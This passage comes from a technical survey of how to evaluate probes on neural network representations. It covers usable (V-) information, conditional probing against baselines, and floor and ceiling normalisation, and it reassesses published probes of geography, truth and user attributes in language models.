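To see how much the parts contribute, they also probed for pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the earlier context changes a token's probability. For triples in Pythia-1B, the best linear probe had an R² of 0.764 when predicting the third token's log-probability given the first two, but only 0.179 when predicting the part that the first token adds. Most of the first score evidently came from simpler statistics. The disjoint split could not have shown this, because it only ruled out memorised triples.

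*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses a classifier on surface features as the control. It studies probes that separate a benchmark's questions from questions the model has not seen, in order to detect whether the model has trained on the benchmark. Such a probe may only be detecting a difference in style between the two sets. The control classifier therefore gets features such as length, punctuation, short strings of characters, and word vectors from before the network's first layer. If it separates the sets as well as the probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that the model memorised the benchmark. The paper uses random labels only to catch leaks between training and test data.

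Subtracting the control's accuracy proved unreliable. In simulations with no contamination, Braun increased the number of surface features from 96 to 1,200. The control classifier had more to learn from the same data, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%. This increased the probe's apparent advantage, and the false alarm rate rose from 3% to 99%. Selectivity avoids this particular problem because the real and control probes take the same vectors as input.

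Braun switched to testing how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, compared with its accuracy at separating two groups of unseen questions. This correction worked in simulation. On real Pythia models, the correction varied between random splits by more than the chance variation it was supposed to be tested against. When Braun accounted for this, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

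## Usable information: limiting the family of probes

Pimentel and colleagues treat a weak probe's low score as an underestimate of the mutual information. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined a different quantity, predictive V-information, for which the low score can be exactly right. It measures how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the property for an observer who can use only the functions in a chosen family V. Later papers also call it usable information.

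### The definition

Each function f in V takes a representation r and returns a probability for every label, written f[r](y). It must also return probabilities for an empty input, written ∅, which stands for having no representation at all. The V-entropy of Y is the lowest cross-entropy that any function in V can reach without the representation, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest that any can reach with it:

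H_V(Y) = minimum over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[∅](y))

H_V(Y | R) = minimum over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[r](y))

Usable information is the difference:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, which functions in V may approach without reaching. The averages are over the true distribution, so the definition doesn't involve a training set. Usable information also depends only on the best function in V, whether or not anyone uses that function. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that both have one bit of usable information, though one always classifies correctly and the other is wrong half the time.

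Xu and colleagues impose one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. If some function in V can output a given distribution, V must also contain a function that outputs that distribution for every input, including ∅, so the observer can always ignore the representation.

Usable information can be negative if a probe can't ignore the representation and make the same prediction it would make without it. Suppose 90% of labels are positive and R is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the label. Take a logistic probe with a weight but no bias term, and let it predict the label frequencies when it has no input. Any weight that raises the probability of "positive" at +1 lowers it at −1, so the best weight is zero, which gives each label a probability of 0.5 and a cross-entropy of 1 bit. Without the representation, the cross-entropy is 0.469 bits, so the usable information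 would be −0.531 bits. A bias term solves the problem because the probe can set its weight to zero and still predict the label frequencies.

The usual linear probes and MLPs have a bias term in their last layer, so they satisfy the condition and can match any label frequencies. For them H_V(Y) is the ordinary entropy H(Y), and the earlier split of the cross-entropy gives

I_V(R → Y) = I(Y;R) − the smallest average divergence in V

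The calculation is the same as for the lower bound on mutual information, but it now estimates usable information. The definition of usable information includes the probe family's limits, so they no longer count as error, and the only remaining errors come from finite data and imperfect training.

### A worked example: exclusive or

In the earlier example, a linear probe could extract nothing about Y from two independent fair bits, here called a and b, even though their mutual information with Y was 1 bit. Y is the exclusive or (XOR) of a and b, so it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

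Take V to be the logistic probes that are linear in their inputs. On a and b, such a probe computes a score

s(a,b) = w₁a + w₂b + c

and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Its loss is log₂(1 + e^s) when Y = 0 and log₂(1 + e^(−s)) when Y = 1. Averaged over the four equally likely inputs, the cross-entropy is

¼ [ℓ(s(0,0)) + ℓ(s(1,1)) + ℓ(−s(0,1)) + ℓ(−s(1,0))], where ℓ(t) = log₂(1 + e^t)

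The function ℓ is convex, so this average is at least ℓ of the average of the four arguments. Because the score is linear, s(0,0) + s(1,1) and s(0,1) + s(1,0) both equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The arguments therefore sum to zero, and the cross-entropy is at least ℓ(0) = 1 bit. Setting all the weights to zero achieves this bound. Since H_V(Y) is also 1 bit, the usable information is zero.

Now add the product ab as a third input. The score

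s = k(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1)

is linear in the three inputs, and it takes these values:

| a | b | ab | Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −k |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | k |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | k |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −k |

The cross-entropy is log₂(1 + e^(−k)), which is about 0.01 bits at k = 5 and approaches zero as k grows. The usable information is therefore 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because anyone with a and b and unlimited computation could have worked out the product.

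The linear probe's result of 0 bits on a and b underestimates the mutual information, but it is the correct value for linearly usable information. Computing ab raises that value to 1 bit.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that language models commonly contain linear directions for the XOR of two features. In the paper's toy network, a linear readout of the XOR needs weights as large as 13.3, compared with 4 for a single feature. There could therefore be less usable information about the XOR for a probe family that limits the size of the weights than for one that doesn't.

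### Encrypted messages and the data-processing inequality

Xu and colleagues' main example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Suppose the opponent uses RSA, a standard cipher, and the public key is known. An observer with unlimited computation could decrypt every message, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with the opponent's plans. For a realistic family of language-processing functions, the encrypted text is nearly useless. With X for the encrypted text and t for decryption,

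I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Xu and colleagues say that computation, such as decryption, can create usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, argue that this violates nothing, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The two groups agree on the mathematics and differ only in what they call information. The data-processing inequality applies to mutual information, which decryption does not change.

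The data processing inequality still holds for usable information when the observer can do the processing itself. If V contains the combined function "apply t, then f" for every f in V, the observer can predict from X anything it can predict from t(X), so processing by t adds no usable information. Encryption breaks the inequality because the functions in V cannot decrypt the message. For linear probes with unlimited weights, rotating or rescaling a vector never adds usable information. If a network computes one vector from another and the new vector has more linearly usable information, some nonlinear step must be responsible.

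Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on videos of two digits moving by fixed rules. They note that every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so it cannot be used to recover the order of the frames. With an image model as V, they could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

### Basic properties

Usable information is never negative, because the observer can ignore R and make the best prediction available without it. It is zero when R and Y are independent. The labels that occur with any particular r then have the same frequencies as the labels overall, so the distribution f[r] does no better on them than the best constant prediction.

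If V contains all functions, it contains the true distribution p(y | r), the smallest divergence is zero, and usable information equals mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from their product. If factoring is hard and V is the set of functions computable in polynomial time, the primes contain far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

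Enlarging V can only lower the two entropies, since the minimum is over more functions. Usable information is the difference between them, so it can move either way. Suppose Y is a fair coin and R is a perfect copy of it, but the functions in V can output only certain probabilities of heads:

| Probabilities allowed | H_V(Y) | H_V(Y given R) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.737 | 0.152 | 1.585 |
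| 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.152 | 0.848 |
| All from 0 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The smallest family forces the observer to be overconfident before seeing R, which makes R look more useful than it is. Usable information under this family even exceeds the 1 bit of mutual information. Allowing a probability of 0.5 removes this overconfidence and lowers the usable information. Allowing every probability raises it again.

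Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) point out in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that a larger family has at least as much usable information as a smaller one if both can model the label frequencies. Ordinary classification probes with a bias term can do this, so their usable information does not decrease as V grows, and it cannot exceed the mutual information.

### R² as a special case

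When the property is a number, such as latitude, a suitable choice of V turns usable information into the familiar R² of linear regression. Let each function in V predict a Gaussian distribution whose mean m is a linear function of r, including a constant term, and whose variance is always ½. With this variance the density at y is e^(−(y − m)²)/√π, so the loss in nats is

(y − m)² + ½ ln π

Without the representation, the best m is the average of Y, and the average squared error is the variance Var(Y). With the representation, the best m is the least-squares regression line, and the average squared error is the variance that the regression fails to explain. The constant cancels in the subtraction:

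I_V(R → Y) = Var(Y) − unexplained variance = R² × Var(Y)

If Y has variance 1, usable information equals R². *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses this version to measure how much adding text improves a forecast based on past values of a time series.

The fixed variance is an odd restriction, since an observer with an accurate regression would normally be more confident. If the observer can also choose the variance, a similar calculation gives usable information of −½ ln(1 − R²). The table compares the two families for a property with variance 1.

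| R² | Usable information, fixed variance (nats) | Usable information, free variance (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The free-variance family contains the fixed-variance family but yields less usable information at the two lower values of R², because choosing the variance there helps the observer more without the representation than with it. A regression probe can therefore behave like the coin example, so studies that report usable information about a numerical target need to specify the family in full.

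### Estimation from finite data

In practice researchers have N examples instead of the true distribution. Xu and colleagues define the empirical V-information, Î_V, by replacing both averages in the definition with averages over the sample. If the log-probabilities that functions in V assign always lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4 Rad_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

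Rad_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well the family can fit noise. Calculating it means giving each of the N examples a random sign, +1 or −1, finding the function in V whose log-probabilities correlate best with the signs, and averaging that correlation over many draws of the signs. It resembles accuracy on a control task, which also measures how well a probe can fit arbitrary labels. For most common families, Rad_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the bound.

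The second term allows for an unlucky sample. It grows with the level of certainty the researcher requires and with B, because a few very confident mistakes can distort an average. For the 203,762 English training words in the 2020 experiments, this term is 0.12 bits with a loss cap of 10 bits and 95% certainty, if we treat the words as independent. The complexity term is added to this.

The guarantee doesn't cover a linear probe with unlimited weights, because such a probe can assign a label a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite B exists. Restricting the weights solves this but changes V, and therefore the quantity being measured. The change can be small. In the XOR example, keeping scores between −5 and 5 lowers the usable information by about 0.01 bits and limits the loss on any one example to about 7.2 bits. For linear regression with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues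 derive a bound that depends on the length of the vectors but not on the number of dimensions in the representation.

Mutual information has no comparable guarantee, because of the limit McAllester and Stratos proved on what can be certified from a sample. Xu and colleagues add that one popular estimator can never give a value above the logarithm of its batch size, and that the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

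More important for probing, Xu and colleagues' bound limits both overestimates and underestimates. A low Î_V doesn't rule out mutual information, but with enough data it does show that every function in V predicts the property poorly. If V is the set of linear functions, a researcher can therefore establish that the property is not linearly usable, although it may be usable in another form.

The bound also assumes that training finds the best function in V for the sample. For a linear probe trained with cross-entropy, this is a convex problem. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) acknowledge that training a large language model isn't guaranteed to find the best function, so they have to assume that it does.

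Most studies also score the probe on fresh examples, where overfitting lowers the estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw this when they trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth pass through the data, test accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak, but the estimates of usable information were at their lowest. The models had begun to assign lower probabilities to the correct labels well before they started predicting wrong ones. When the true value is zero, an estimate can also be slightly negative, so Zhang and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.01 bits.

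### Pointwise V-information

Usable information is an average over examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues also defined its value for a single example, called pointwise V-information or PVI:

PVI(r → y) = log₂ g′[r](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the function in V that best predicts the label with the representation, and g is the one that best predicts it without the representation. PVI is how many bits r adds to the log-probability of the correct label, and its average over all examples is I_V(R → Y).

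In the earlier example of nouns and verbs, the value a occurs with a noun 80% of the time. Seeing a raises the probability of "noun" from 0.5 to 0.8, so a noun with this value has a PVI of log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 bits. It lowers the probability of "verb" from 0.5 to 0.2, so a verb with the same value has a PVI of log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.322 bits. The average of the two, weighted by their frequencies, is 0.278 bits, as before.

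Negative values occur even though the probe in this example is perfect. The option to ignore R guarantees that the representation helps on average, but the observer must use one function for all examples, so it cannot ignore R only where R misleads. A prediction can be correct even when its PVI is negative. For example, if the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the PVI is −0.17 bits.

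Ethayarajh and colleagues used PVI to find difficult or mislabelled examples. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the lowest value they list is −4.6 bits, for "Wash you!", which the dataset labels as ungrammatical. With the sentence as input, BERT gave that label about a twenty-fifth of the probability it gave without the sentence. Some of the other sentences with very low values were mislabelled.

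A probe's PVI can likewise show which words account for its score. But the values depend on the distribution the probe learned from. "That was great!" can have a different PVI in a set of film reviews than in a set of restaurant reviews. For the same reason, measuring the usable information for a subset of the data requires training new probes on that subset alone, rather than averaging the existing PVI values over it.

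### The family as a hypothesis

The main objection to usable information is that its value depends on V, and the theory gives no rule for choosing V. For the bits a and b, the usable information is 0 with linear probes and 1 bit with probes that can multiply their inputs. If V contains only constant predictions, every representation has zero usable information about everything.

Even the ranking of two representations can depend on the probe family, so calling one more informative makes no sense without specifying the family. Suppose the target is the XOR of a and b, the first representation consists of a and b, and the second is a single bit that matches the XOR 80% of the time. Linear probes find 0 bits of information about the target in the first representation and 0.278 bits in the second. Probes that can multiply find 1 bit in the first and 0.278 bits in the second.

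Xu and colleagues found a practical version of this problem in fair representation learning, where developers train features so that an adversary, usually a neural network, cannot use them to predict a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. On three datasets, features that hid the attribute from one family of networks often failed to hide it from others. Features with no usable information about gender for the adversary used in training could therefore still have some for other networks.

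Hewitt and colleagues reply that the choice of V expresses a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. A researcher who chooses linear probes proposes that the network encodes part of speech in a linear form, and the usable information measures how much information about the label is available in that form. They cite work on syntax, where one study proposed that distances between words in a parse tree correspond to squared distances between their vectors after a linear transformation, and later studies proposed other geometries that might fit better. Each proposal defines a different V, and researchers can compare them on the same representations.

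This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because every probing study chooses a family, explicitly or not. Even mutual information depends on a choice of V. It takes V to be all functions, which gives an injective network's representation the same value as its input. The reply doesn't help a researcher who has no hypothesis about the encoding and only wants to know how much a layer encodes about syntax. Hewitt and colleagues accept this limit. They make no claim about which V is correct and say that the reasons for choosing one must come from outside the theory.

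Usable information also does not depend on how many examples a probe needs to find the best function in V. Two representations can have the same linearly usable information even if a linear probe needs a hundred times as many labels with one as with the other. Codelength and Bayesian mutual information take the amount of data into account.

### Uses in 2026

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, apply the measure to model stitching, in which researchers feed one network's representation through a small trained connection into the later layers of another and check how well the combined network performs. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the combined network's extra cross-entropy over the unmodified second network equals the usable information that the second representation has beyond the first. Here V consists of the second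 network's later layers, with or without a connection in front. Two representations may look different when the connection can only rotate vectors but be equivalent when it can be nonlinear. Similarity also depends on the direction of stitching, so researchers have to test both directions.

*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) uses the theory to explain a puzzle in data compression. By the data-processing inequality, a transformer's deeper layers should take no more bits to encode than its earlier ones, but in experiments they took more. The paper argues that a practical compressor is also a limited observer, and that the deeper layers can have distributions that are harder for it to model.

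Frey and Ethayarajh used a language model as V to study more than six million product listings on Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini make selection decisions about listings, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. After the release of ChatGPT, the text contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions, over 40% of the largest possible increase. The increase also appeared with model families other than Llama. A separate study with people found little or no change in the information they could use.

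*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from an observer with limited computation, but its measure, epiplexity, doesn't need a label. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that such an observer can learn from a dataset, excluding the part that stays unpredictable. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost no epiplexity, because the observer cannot tell it from noise without the seed, even though a short program produced it.

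## Measuring what a representation adds beyond a baseline

Some of the usable information in a representation may be simple information that the network has only passed along, such as word identity. Researchers usually measure what the network has added by training a second probe on a baseline and subtracting its score from the first probe's. A common baseline is the network's own embedding layer, which gives each word a vector regardless of context. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing, and they point out that it understates what the network has added when the representation has lost something that the baseline contains.

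### Why subtraction misleads

Suppose Y consists of two independent fair bits. The baseline B contains the first bit, the representation R contains the second, and linear probes can read both.

| Input to the probe | Remaining uncertainty about Y (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 |
| B and R together | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting the baseline's score gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, but an observer who already has B learns the whole second bit from R, so the conditional information is 1 bit. If R were just a copy of B, subtraction would also give 0 bits, which would then be the correct value.

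Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example in which the word "record" occurs twice in a sentence, once as a noun and once as a verb. A baseline without context gives both occurrences the same tag, so it tags 75% of the words correctly. A hypothetical representation encodes a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's usual one. A probe on this representation alone is right 25% of the time, so the baselined score is −50 percentage points. A probe on both the baseline and the representation tags every word correctly, a gain of 25 points over the baseline.

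### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues' alternative, conditional probing, also trains two probes, but gives the baseline to both:

1. Choose a baseline B and a probe family V.
2. Train one probe on B followed by a blank, which is a vector of zeros as long as R.
3. Train another probe from the same family on B followed by R.
4. Score both on held-out examples and subtract the first score from the second. With cross-entropy, where lower is better, subtract the second from the first.

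The zeros are only placeholders, and any other constant would work. Because both probes receive B, R's score does not depend on whether R repeats what B contains.

With cross-entropy as the score, the result estimates conditional V-information. Write f[b,r] for the label probabilities that a function f in V returns for the two inputs. Then

H_V(Y | B) = minimum over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[b,0](y))

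H_V(Y | B,R) = minimum over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[b,r](y))

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B,R)

Hewitt and colleagues extend the condition of optional ignorance to several inputs. The observer can then ignore R and use B alone, so conditional V-information, like ordinary V-information, is never negative.

The baselined score is H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R). Comparing it with the definition above shows exactly what subtraction gets wrong:

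baselined score = I_V(R → Y | B) − I_V(B → Y | R)

The last term is what the baseline adds to the representation, so subtraction is accurate only when that term is close to zero. The term is exactly zero for perfect probes and a baseline computed from R, which is why Pimentel and colleagues could define their gain as a conditional mutual information and still estimate it by subtraction. Real probes are more limited, so a baseline computed from R can still improve their predictions.

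The information R adds about Y given B can also exceed the information R provides about Y on its own. If Y is the exclusive or of a bit in B and a bit in R, neither input alone gives probes that can multiply any information about Y, but adding R to B gives them 1 bit.

### Part of speech in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and Liang had suggested that word identity might explain why ELMo's first layer leads in part-of-speech tagging. In 2021, Hewitt and colleagues tested this with linear probes on English text, using ELMo's embedding layer as the baseline. The table gives their results in bits.

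| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For the coarse tags, conditioning on the embeddings halves the first layer's lead, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so word identity seems to explain about half of it. By the formula above, the embeddings would add 0.02 bits to the first layer and 0.04 to the second, so the second layer has lost more of what a linear probe could read from the word alone.

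These differences are small. For sentiment, the first layer's baselined score is 0.01 bits higher than its conditional score. This would be impossible with exact values, so rounding and estimation error can evidently amount to about 0.01 bits.

The change was clearer in RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer from 2019. Information about part of speech appeared to decline in the later layers when measured by baselined scores. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the embeddings declined, while the rest persisted into deep layers. The network was therefore mostly losing word identity as it went deeper, which a researcher using subtraction could have mistaken for a loss of part of speech. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels but left the trends for named entities and sentiment unchanged.

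### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A gain of 0.2 bits over a baseline is large if only 0.25 bits were available and small if 2 were. Garg therefore compares a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the best R² that anyone could reach from a restricted part of the input, O, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could reach from the full input, X:

floor = 1 − (average of Var(Y | O)) / Var(Y)

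ceiling = 1 − (average of Var(Y | X)) / Var(Y)

The difference between them is the headroom. The probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

recovered share = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. The target depended on how much each gene's activity varies between cells, and the floor used only sequencing depth, a measure of how thoroughly the cells were sampled. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but sequencing depth alone gave 0.60 and 0.13, and the ceiling was 0.97 on both. The probe therefore recovered similar shares of the gap between floor and ceiling, 57% and 52%.

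The numerator is still a subtraction, so the recovered share falls when the representation has discarded information in O. In the two-bit example, the same formula, computed in bits, gives a share of 0. Garg also defines a conditional version, which gives the probe both O and the representation, and its share for this example is 1. With exact values, the simpler version can understate what the representation adds but cannot overstate it.

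Headroom can disappear in two ways. Suppose Y depends on O and on a hidden variable Z, which the network has to infer from E, the rest of the input.

With weak target sensitivity, Y hardly depends on Z. If changing Z by one unit changes Y by at most L, then

headroom ≤ (average of L² Var(Z | O)) / Var(Y)

Even perfect knowledge of Z would then improve the prediction very little, and the floor rises towards the ceiling.

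With weak identification, Y may depend strongly on Z, but E reveals little about it. If Z can change Y by at most M in total, then

headroom ≤ M² I(E;Z | O) / (2 Var(Y))

with the conditional mutual information in nats. If the evidence hardly changes an observer's beliefs about Z, it cannot change the prediction of Y much either, so the ceiling falls towards the floor.

### When the data change

Garg's transformers for combining simulated research studies show why the reference points matter. Each transformer had to estimate the overall effect from the reported effects and sampling variances of 32 studies. The best weights for the studies depend on the sampling variances and on a hidden quantity, how much the true effects differ between studies. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the reported effects.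 Probe scores fell on changed data, in which the studies were much noisier. The table gives the results for the largest transformer.

| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Recovered share | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The recovered share rose slightly, but the rise is well within the variation between training runs. Most of the headroom disappeared because the ceiling dropped by 0.35, so the main cause was weak identification, meaning that the noisier effects carried less information about the hidden quantity.

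For a numerical property, conditional probing scores a representation by the gain in R² from adding it to the baseline. With linear probes, this gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom that Garg estimated with linear probes fell by about the same proportion. Conditional probing without a ceiling would have been misleading here, because the smaller gain on its own looks like a sign of a worse representation.

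Although the share stayed steady, the transformer's prediction error rose from 1.03 times that of a reference method to 2.08 times on the new data. The reference method is given the hidden quantity and the transformer isn't, so some of the extra error was unavoidable, but the representation may also have kept information that the transformer didn't use well.

### Published probes of geography

Garg used the same approach to reassess published language-model probes. The baseline scores came from classifiers and regressions trained on the same examples as the probes, but using only short sequences of characters or words from the text.

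These floors differ in meaning from the exact ones in the simulation. A place's name nearly determines its coordinates, so an exact floor would be close to 1. Garg instead measures how much a model can learn from the spelling with the probe's training data. The headroom therefore includes any information about the place that the language model learned in its own training. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because nobody can estimate it from the training examples alone.

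The table shows the results for Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes on two sizes of Llama-2, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Floor | Probe's R², 7B | Probe's R², 70B | Recovered share, 7B | Recovered share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
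| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling explains a large part of the raw scores for world and US places, but the probes still recover 63% to 77% of the headroom above what spelling explains. So the claim that Llama-2 has geographical information beyond the spelling of names holds at this scale.

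For New York City, the larger model's score falls within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37 and the smaller model's falls below it, so neither shows a gain over the floor. Many of the names contain a borough or a number that gives away the location. A larger model may simply make better use of these clues, without forming the map of the city that Gurnee and Tegmark suggested larger models might form.

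### Truth and user attributes

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could separate true statements from false ones. Garg found that predictions based on wording alone were close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but 97% to 99% accurate on statements comparing two numbers. A probe's high score on those comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

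Transfer to another dataset is a better test, because clues in one dataset's wording may not work in another. Probes trained on number comparisons scored 97% on translations between Spanish and English, while the text classifier scored 49%. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 96% and 99% on negated translations, against 50% for the text classifier.

Some transfers failed. Probes trained only on ordinary statements about cities scored 75% on the negated versions with one model and 37% with a larger one. The text classifier scored 35%, below chance, because "not" reverses the label but leaves nearly all the other words the same. Garg doesn't calculate a recovered share here because a below-chance score is not a sensible baseline.

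A representation can also contain information about a label when a probe scores below chance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on simple facts separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly at layers 4 to 10, but with the two labels reversed. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

The results for user attributes were much weaker. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on Llama-2-Chat could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The table compares the percentage accuracy of their best probes with that of Garg's text classifier. For the last column, Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat.

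| Attribute | Published probe | Text classifier | Text classifier, other author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 98 | 88 |
| Gender | 94 | 92 | 76 |
| Education | 96 | 97 | not available |
| Socioeconomic status | 97 | 96 | 90 |

Every probe in the table scored within the 95% interval for the text classifier. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the model, scored slightly below the classifier. The conversations came from language models playing users with a given attribute, so the text made the attribute obvious. The drop in the last column suggests that the classifier also learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations.

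### Who chooses the baseline

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. On Gurnee and Tegmark's world places dataset, the averaged word vectors that Barenholtz used reached an R² of about 0.6 at best, against about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B. A second baseline, static vectors for each place from a model trained on Wikipedia, reached 0.79. If the highest achievable R² is 1, Llama-2 closes about 73% of the gap between the first baseline and that maximum, but only about half of the gap for the second.

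The second baseline starts with each name already matched to a place, whereas Llama-2 has to infer the place from the name, so the baseline is not restricted information in Garg's sense. It can test whether fixed word associations could support the same score, but not what Llama-2 adds to the text. Barenholtz also appended static vectors to the activations, and R² rose by at most 0.01. The baseline therefore added almost nothing to the representation, so subtraction and conditional probing would give nearly the same result here.

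A weak baseline can make an ordinary result look impressive. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) uses probes to predict which ingredients a language model will avoid in a dish. Every probe beat the 65.0% accuracy of always giving the most common answer. But some ingredients are avoided far more often than others, and predicting only from how often each one is avoided gives 77.4% accuracy. The probes' advantage over this baseline was modest and limited to some layers and ingredients.

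A representation's measured advantage over a baseline depends on the probe as well as the baseline's input. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, predicted how strongly readers stress each word of a sentence. A linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the same probe on the embedding layer. A BiLSTM, a network that processes the sentence in both directions, reached 66.6% on random vectors that only identified the words. The best language model reached 68.0% with the same kind of BiLSTM. The language models' advantage was 3.8 points with a probe that processes each word separately and 1.4 points with one that can model context itself.

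Zhang and Bowman compared trained networks with an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same probe on many randomised networks and checking how often it scores as high on them as on the trained network. Even a clear difference may reflect only word associations, because training also improves a network's word vectors.

Another option is to choose test examples on which simple clues fail. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time and the text-based classifiers about 62%. The probes must have used information that these classifiers missed, although the gap could be quite different on ordinary requests.

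A baseline that matches the probe can be useful. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes and simple word-sequence classifiers both separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not. The classifiers' success showed that the texts contained the necessary information, so missing information could not explain the poor answers.

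Garg recommends choosing O, X and Y before looking at any probe scores. When several baselines are reasonable, researchers should report a series in which each baseline includes the previous one. In a test on a chemistry model, the recovered share for one molecular property fell only from 0.71 to 0.69 across four such baselines, but for one linear probe on Othello-GPT it fell from 0.33 to −0.30.

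### Estimation error and scores near the floor

Outside simulations, the floor and ceiling are estimates. If the model that estimates the floor is too weak, the floor is too low and the recovered share is usually too high. An underestimated ceiling also inflates the share. In the original simulated data, the ceiling estimated with linear probes was 0.63, while the exact ceiling was 0.82. The recovered share for a linear probe on the transformer was 0.95 with the estimated ceiling but would have been about 0.73 with the exact one.

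In the reassessment of language-model probes, the shares are subject to two errors that work in opposite directions. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive share, but using a weak text classifier makes the share too high, because a better classifier would raise the floor. Garg therefore treats these shares as approximate.

When the gap between the floor and the ceiling is small, small errors in accuracy cause large errors in the recovered share. With a floor of 0.98 and a ceiling of 1, a change of one percentage point in the probe's accuracy changes the recovered share by 50 percentage points. For education, the probe's accuracy was about one point below the text classifier's, but its recovered share was −0.24. Comparing the accuracies directly is more informative in such cases.

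A score at or below the floor also doesn't show that the representation lacks the property. A model could score 98% on the role-played conversations whether it represented its user's age in detail or only preserved the wording. Distinguishing these cases would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the user's age.

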